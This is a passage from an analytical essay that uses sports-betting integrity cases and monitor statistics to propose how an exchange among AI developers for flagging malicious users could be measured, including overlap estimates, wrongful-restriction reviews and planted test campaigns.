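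On December 7, 2026, a jury convicted Clase of conspiring with gamblers to rig pitches. It convicted Ortiz of a money laundering conspiracy but acquitted him of three other charges (Associated Press' *Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026)).

| | First suspect bets | First known alert | First action by the league | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | January 2024 | March 2024 | Life ban, four weeks after the flagged game | Guilty plea in July 2024 |
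| Rozier | March 23, 2023 | The same day | An investigation that found no violation | Arrest after 31 months |
| Clase and Ortiz | 2023 | June 2025 | Paid leave within about three weeks | Indictment after five months, verdict after 18 |

Even in the baseball case, the public can't tell how quickly the monitor worked. Sports Illustrated describes one alert covering both games, which would mean that IC360 sent it 12 days or more after the first pitch. Legal Sports Report's *Guardians Pitcher Ortiz Under Investigation For MLB Betting* describes two alerts, the first on June 15, the day of that pitch. Both accounts rely on ESPN. An exchange should record the time of each step automatically so that its members don't end up disputing the timing of their own cases.

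The table also shows why convictions are a poor way to judge a monitor. US Integrity acted faster on Rozier than anyone seems to have acted on Porter, yet Rozier's case took far longer because the league couldn't establish what he had done. The three cases also can't show what share of fixes monitors catch, since they are famous partly because somebody caught them. In a statement quoted by the law firm Duane Morris, the NBA said that operators spotted the Rozier bets in real time "because the bets were placed legally". If the gamblers had used illegal bookmakers, there might have been no alert and no case.

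### Two years of unflagged pitches

The Clase case is also the best example of something monitors missed. The first known alert was about Ortiz, but Defector's *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything* (2026) points out that the indictment lists suspicious pitches by Clase going back to 2023. Gamblers could therefore have bet on rigged pitches for about two years before any publicly known alert. A monitor may have sent an earlier warning privately, but if so, it didn't stop the scheme.

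Prosecutors accused Clase of rigging 18 pitches, but watching the games wouldn't have helped much in detecting them. Bo Naylor, who caught seven of them, testified that they weren't unusual and that most fitted the team's scouting report. The evidence was in the bets, and bets on one pitch are smaller and more scattered than bets on a whole game.

*Witness* (Purdum, 2026) reports that a gambler testified at trial that the inside information about Clase's pitches stopped because of the scrutiny that followed an unrelated scandal, in which the baseball star Shohei Ohtani's interpreter had stolen from him to pay gambling debts. If so, publicity deterred the scheme for a while without anyone detecting it. Alerts would fall in such a period, but they would also fall if fixers got better at hiding.

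Baseball has since limited bets on individual pitches to $200 and stopped operators from including them in combined bets. This makes rigging a pitch less profitable, but it will also make any rigged bet smaller and harder to notice, so alerts about pitches would probably drop whether or not the rigging stopped. AI developers will see the same effect when they tighten a model's refusals on a dangerous subject and users stop asking openly about it.

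Monitors can also flag a case and then wrongly clear it. Damon Jones, a former NBA player and coach, admitted taking part in a scheme that used non-public news about injuries and line-ups to win bets, according to *Former National Basketball Association Player and Coach Damon Jones Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. Because well-informed betting is often innocent, a reviewer who saw only that the bettors were well informed might have cleared them. A sample of cleared cases therefore needs a second review too.

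A good test of a monitor would be to compare its old alerts with fixed matches that somebody else uncovered. Belgian police tied the Sargsyan ring to 375 suspicious tennis matches by investigating the people involved. The operator of a monitor that was running at the time could count how many of those matches it had flagged. If it had flagged 75, it would have caught a fifth of them. No operator seems to have published such a comparison.

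### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for two monitors. Suppose one finds 200 true cases, another finds 150, and 60 are on both lists:

estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

The second monitor found 60 of the first one's 200 cases, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all cases, its 150 cases imply a total of 500. The two monitors together found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 cases, so they would have missed about 210. Chance alone could put the real total between about 420 and 580. With a tenth as many cases, as an AI exchange might have in its first year, the range would be from 29 (the number already found) to nearly 70.

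The calculation assumes that a case found by one monitor is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, both are more likely to catch careless fixers than careful ones. Suppose there are 800 fixes, half crude and half careful, and each monitor finds 50% of the crude ones and 5% of the careful ones. Each monitor then has 220 cases and they share 101, which gives an estimate of 479. That is 321 too low, mostly because the method undercounts careful fixes. The estimate also excludes fixes that neither monitor could detect, such as those with bets only at illegal bookmakers.

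Two other mistakes push the estimate up. If 50 of each monitor's cases are false alarms that the other doesn't share, the lists contain only 150 and 100 real cases, and the estimate should be 250 instead of 500. The estimate will also be too high if the monitors cover different sports, because they then have little chance of finding the same fix.

Neither IBIA nor Sportradar publishes how many cases they have in common, which is needed to estimate the total number of fixed matches, including those both missed. In 2025, IBIA reported 74 tennis alerts and Sportradar reported 78 suspicious tennis matches. If each alert is one match and every suspicion is correct, an overlap of 40 would suggest 144 fixed matches, while an overlap of 10 would suggest 577. The two organizations could compare lists privately and publish only the overlap, which would be more informative to the public than either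 total.

AI developers can't apply the method directly to each other's lists, because many users never go to a second developer. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 malicious users are at one developer and 200 of them are also at another. If the second developer has 1,000 malicious users as well, there are 1,800 in all. Suppose each developer catches 900 of its 1,000, and 162 users are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 5,000, almost three times the true number.

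This method works better inside one company that has two ways of finding the same accounts. Looking only at fraud, a developer could compare the accounts its conversation filter flagged with those its payment team linked to stolen cards. Because the two methods use different evidence, they are less likely to miss the same accounts than two filters would be. Both would still miss a careful fraudster with a legitimate card, so the developer should treat the result as a minimum.

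When one member finds an account after reading another's alert, the two detections aren't independent. Before opening an alert, each member should therefore log the accounts it has already flagged. Without that log, nobody can use the overlap between members' detections to estimate what they missed.

### What AI developers publish

Much less data is public for AI. The Frontier Model Forum publishes no counts of its members' alerts or their outcomes. Developers' threat reports do include counts, such as disrupted networks in OpenAI's and fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's, but these totals have the same weakness as IBIA's, because a developer that looks harder will report more.

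The A2Z influence operation is the best public example of one developer's information helping another, but that help didn't depend on an exchange. The best-known case that monitoring missed is the Tumbler Ridge killer's second ChatGPT account. Like Clase's pitches, it came to light because someone outside the monitoring system had reason to look.

The Forum's exchange may have helped its members find many dangerous users, but outsiders can't tell from this record. Like Lantern, the companies also don't publish how often they restrict innocent people. IBIA's figures are flawed, but critics can examine and dispute them. The Forum could allow the same scrutiny by publishing a few totals a year, none of which would help an attacker.

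### Measures for an AI exchange

Any single measure can improve without the exchange getting better at finding misuse, so members need several. The last column shows how each measure can mislead.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can improve for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reply time | Median and slowest tenth, for urgent and ordinary alerts separately | Members search less carefully |
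| Corroboration rate | Share of alerts for which another member finds matching activity | Members send only obvious cases |
| New finds | Accounts that recipients found because of an alert and hadn't already flagged | Members count weak matches |
| Time to first flag | From an account's first harmful use to the first flag | Members leave out slow campaigns |
| Confirmed cases | Share of each year's alerts later confirmed, cleared or still unknown | Members avoid difficult cases |
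| Wrongful restrictions | Share of restricted accounts that a fresh review finds innocent | Members restrict hardly anyone |
| Planted test cases | Share of staged campaigns that members find | Staff learn to recognise the tests |

New finds matter most, because they measure what the exchange adds. Suppose an alert leads to 12 matching accounts at other developers, which had already flagged seven of them. This counts as one successful alert in the corroboration rate, but the exchange led to the discovery of only the other five accounts. If new finds stay near zero while corroboration is high, members are mostly telling each other what they already know, which can still help them judge a case but doesn't uncover more accounts.

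Confirmed cases should stay with the year of the original alert, to avoid the mistake of dividing 54 by 300. These figures are invented:

| 100 alerts sent in 2027 | Confirmed | Cleared | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| After three years | 14 | 30 | 56 |

After three years, precision is at least 14%, if every unknown case was innocent, and at most 70%, if every one was guilty. This range narrows as results come in. A case should count as confirmed only on strict grounds, such as a conviction, an admission or physical evidence, and not just because two developers agree.

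Appeals won't reveal most wrongful restrictions, because many people move to another chatbot instead. Suppose members restrict 2,000 accounts and 40 users appeal successfully, which suggests an error rate of 2%. An outside reviewer then examines a random sample of 200 restricted accounts, without seeing the original decisions, and judges 16 of them innocent. That is 8% of the sample, which implies about 160 wrongful restrictions overall, four times the number found through appeals. With a sample of this size, the true number could be between about 85 and 235, so the reviewer should repeat the review every year and combine the results.

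### Planting test cases

Staged campaigns are the only measure here for which someone knows the right answer in advance. An outside team would open accounts at several developers and split a task among them, as real attackers might. The task should look dangerous to a reviewer but be unable to produce anything harmful, such as making a substance that doesn't exist. One senior person at each developer would know about the test and could stop it. The reviewers and the coordinator wouldn't know, but an automatic block would prevent anyone from referring a test case to the police.

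Twenty tests a year would be affordable but would give only a rough estimate of members' recall. If members found 12 of the 20, the estimate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 39% to 78%. It would probably also be too high for attackers with new ideas, because the tests will reflect what their designers can imagine. Changing the outside team every year would help, as would basing some tests on real cases that members had missed.

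The team should also plant innocent accounts, posing as people such as a toxicologist, a crime novelist and a student with a tactless essay question. These accounts would show how often members restrict harmless people, and whether a second developer clears a wrongly restricted account or follows the first developer's lead. A few dozen of them could directly test the fear behind the blacklist objection.

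Planted tests take reviewers' time from real cases, but 20 small campaigns a year would take only a modest amount of time, and the coordinator can postpone a test during an emergency. A bigger concern is that reviewers may take a real threat less seriously if they suspect it is a test. Members should tell staff that tests are rare and that ignoring one counts as a failure.

Tests also allow a proper experiment, which would be dangerous with real cases. Suppose the outside team stages 40 campaigns over two years, each at two developers. Whenever the first developer files an alert, the system circulates it or holds it back at random. Holding it back harms nobody because the campaign is fake. If the second developer finds 14 of 20 campaigns with an alert and 6 of 20 without one, the exchange has more than doubled the detection rate, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in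 30 times.

Members should agree before the experiment on what would count as failure. For instance, they might decide to redesign the exchange if alerts raise detection by less than ten percentage points, though they would need several hundred tests to measure a difference that small. With 40 tests, they can find out only whether the exchange makes a large difference. Requiring a large difference is reasonable because a customer-level exchange reduces privacy.
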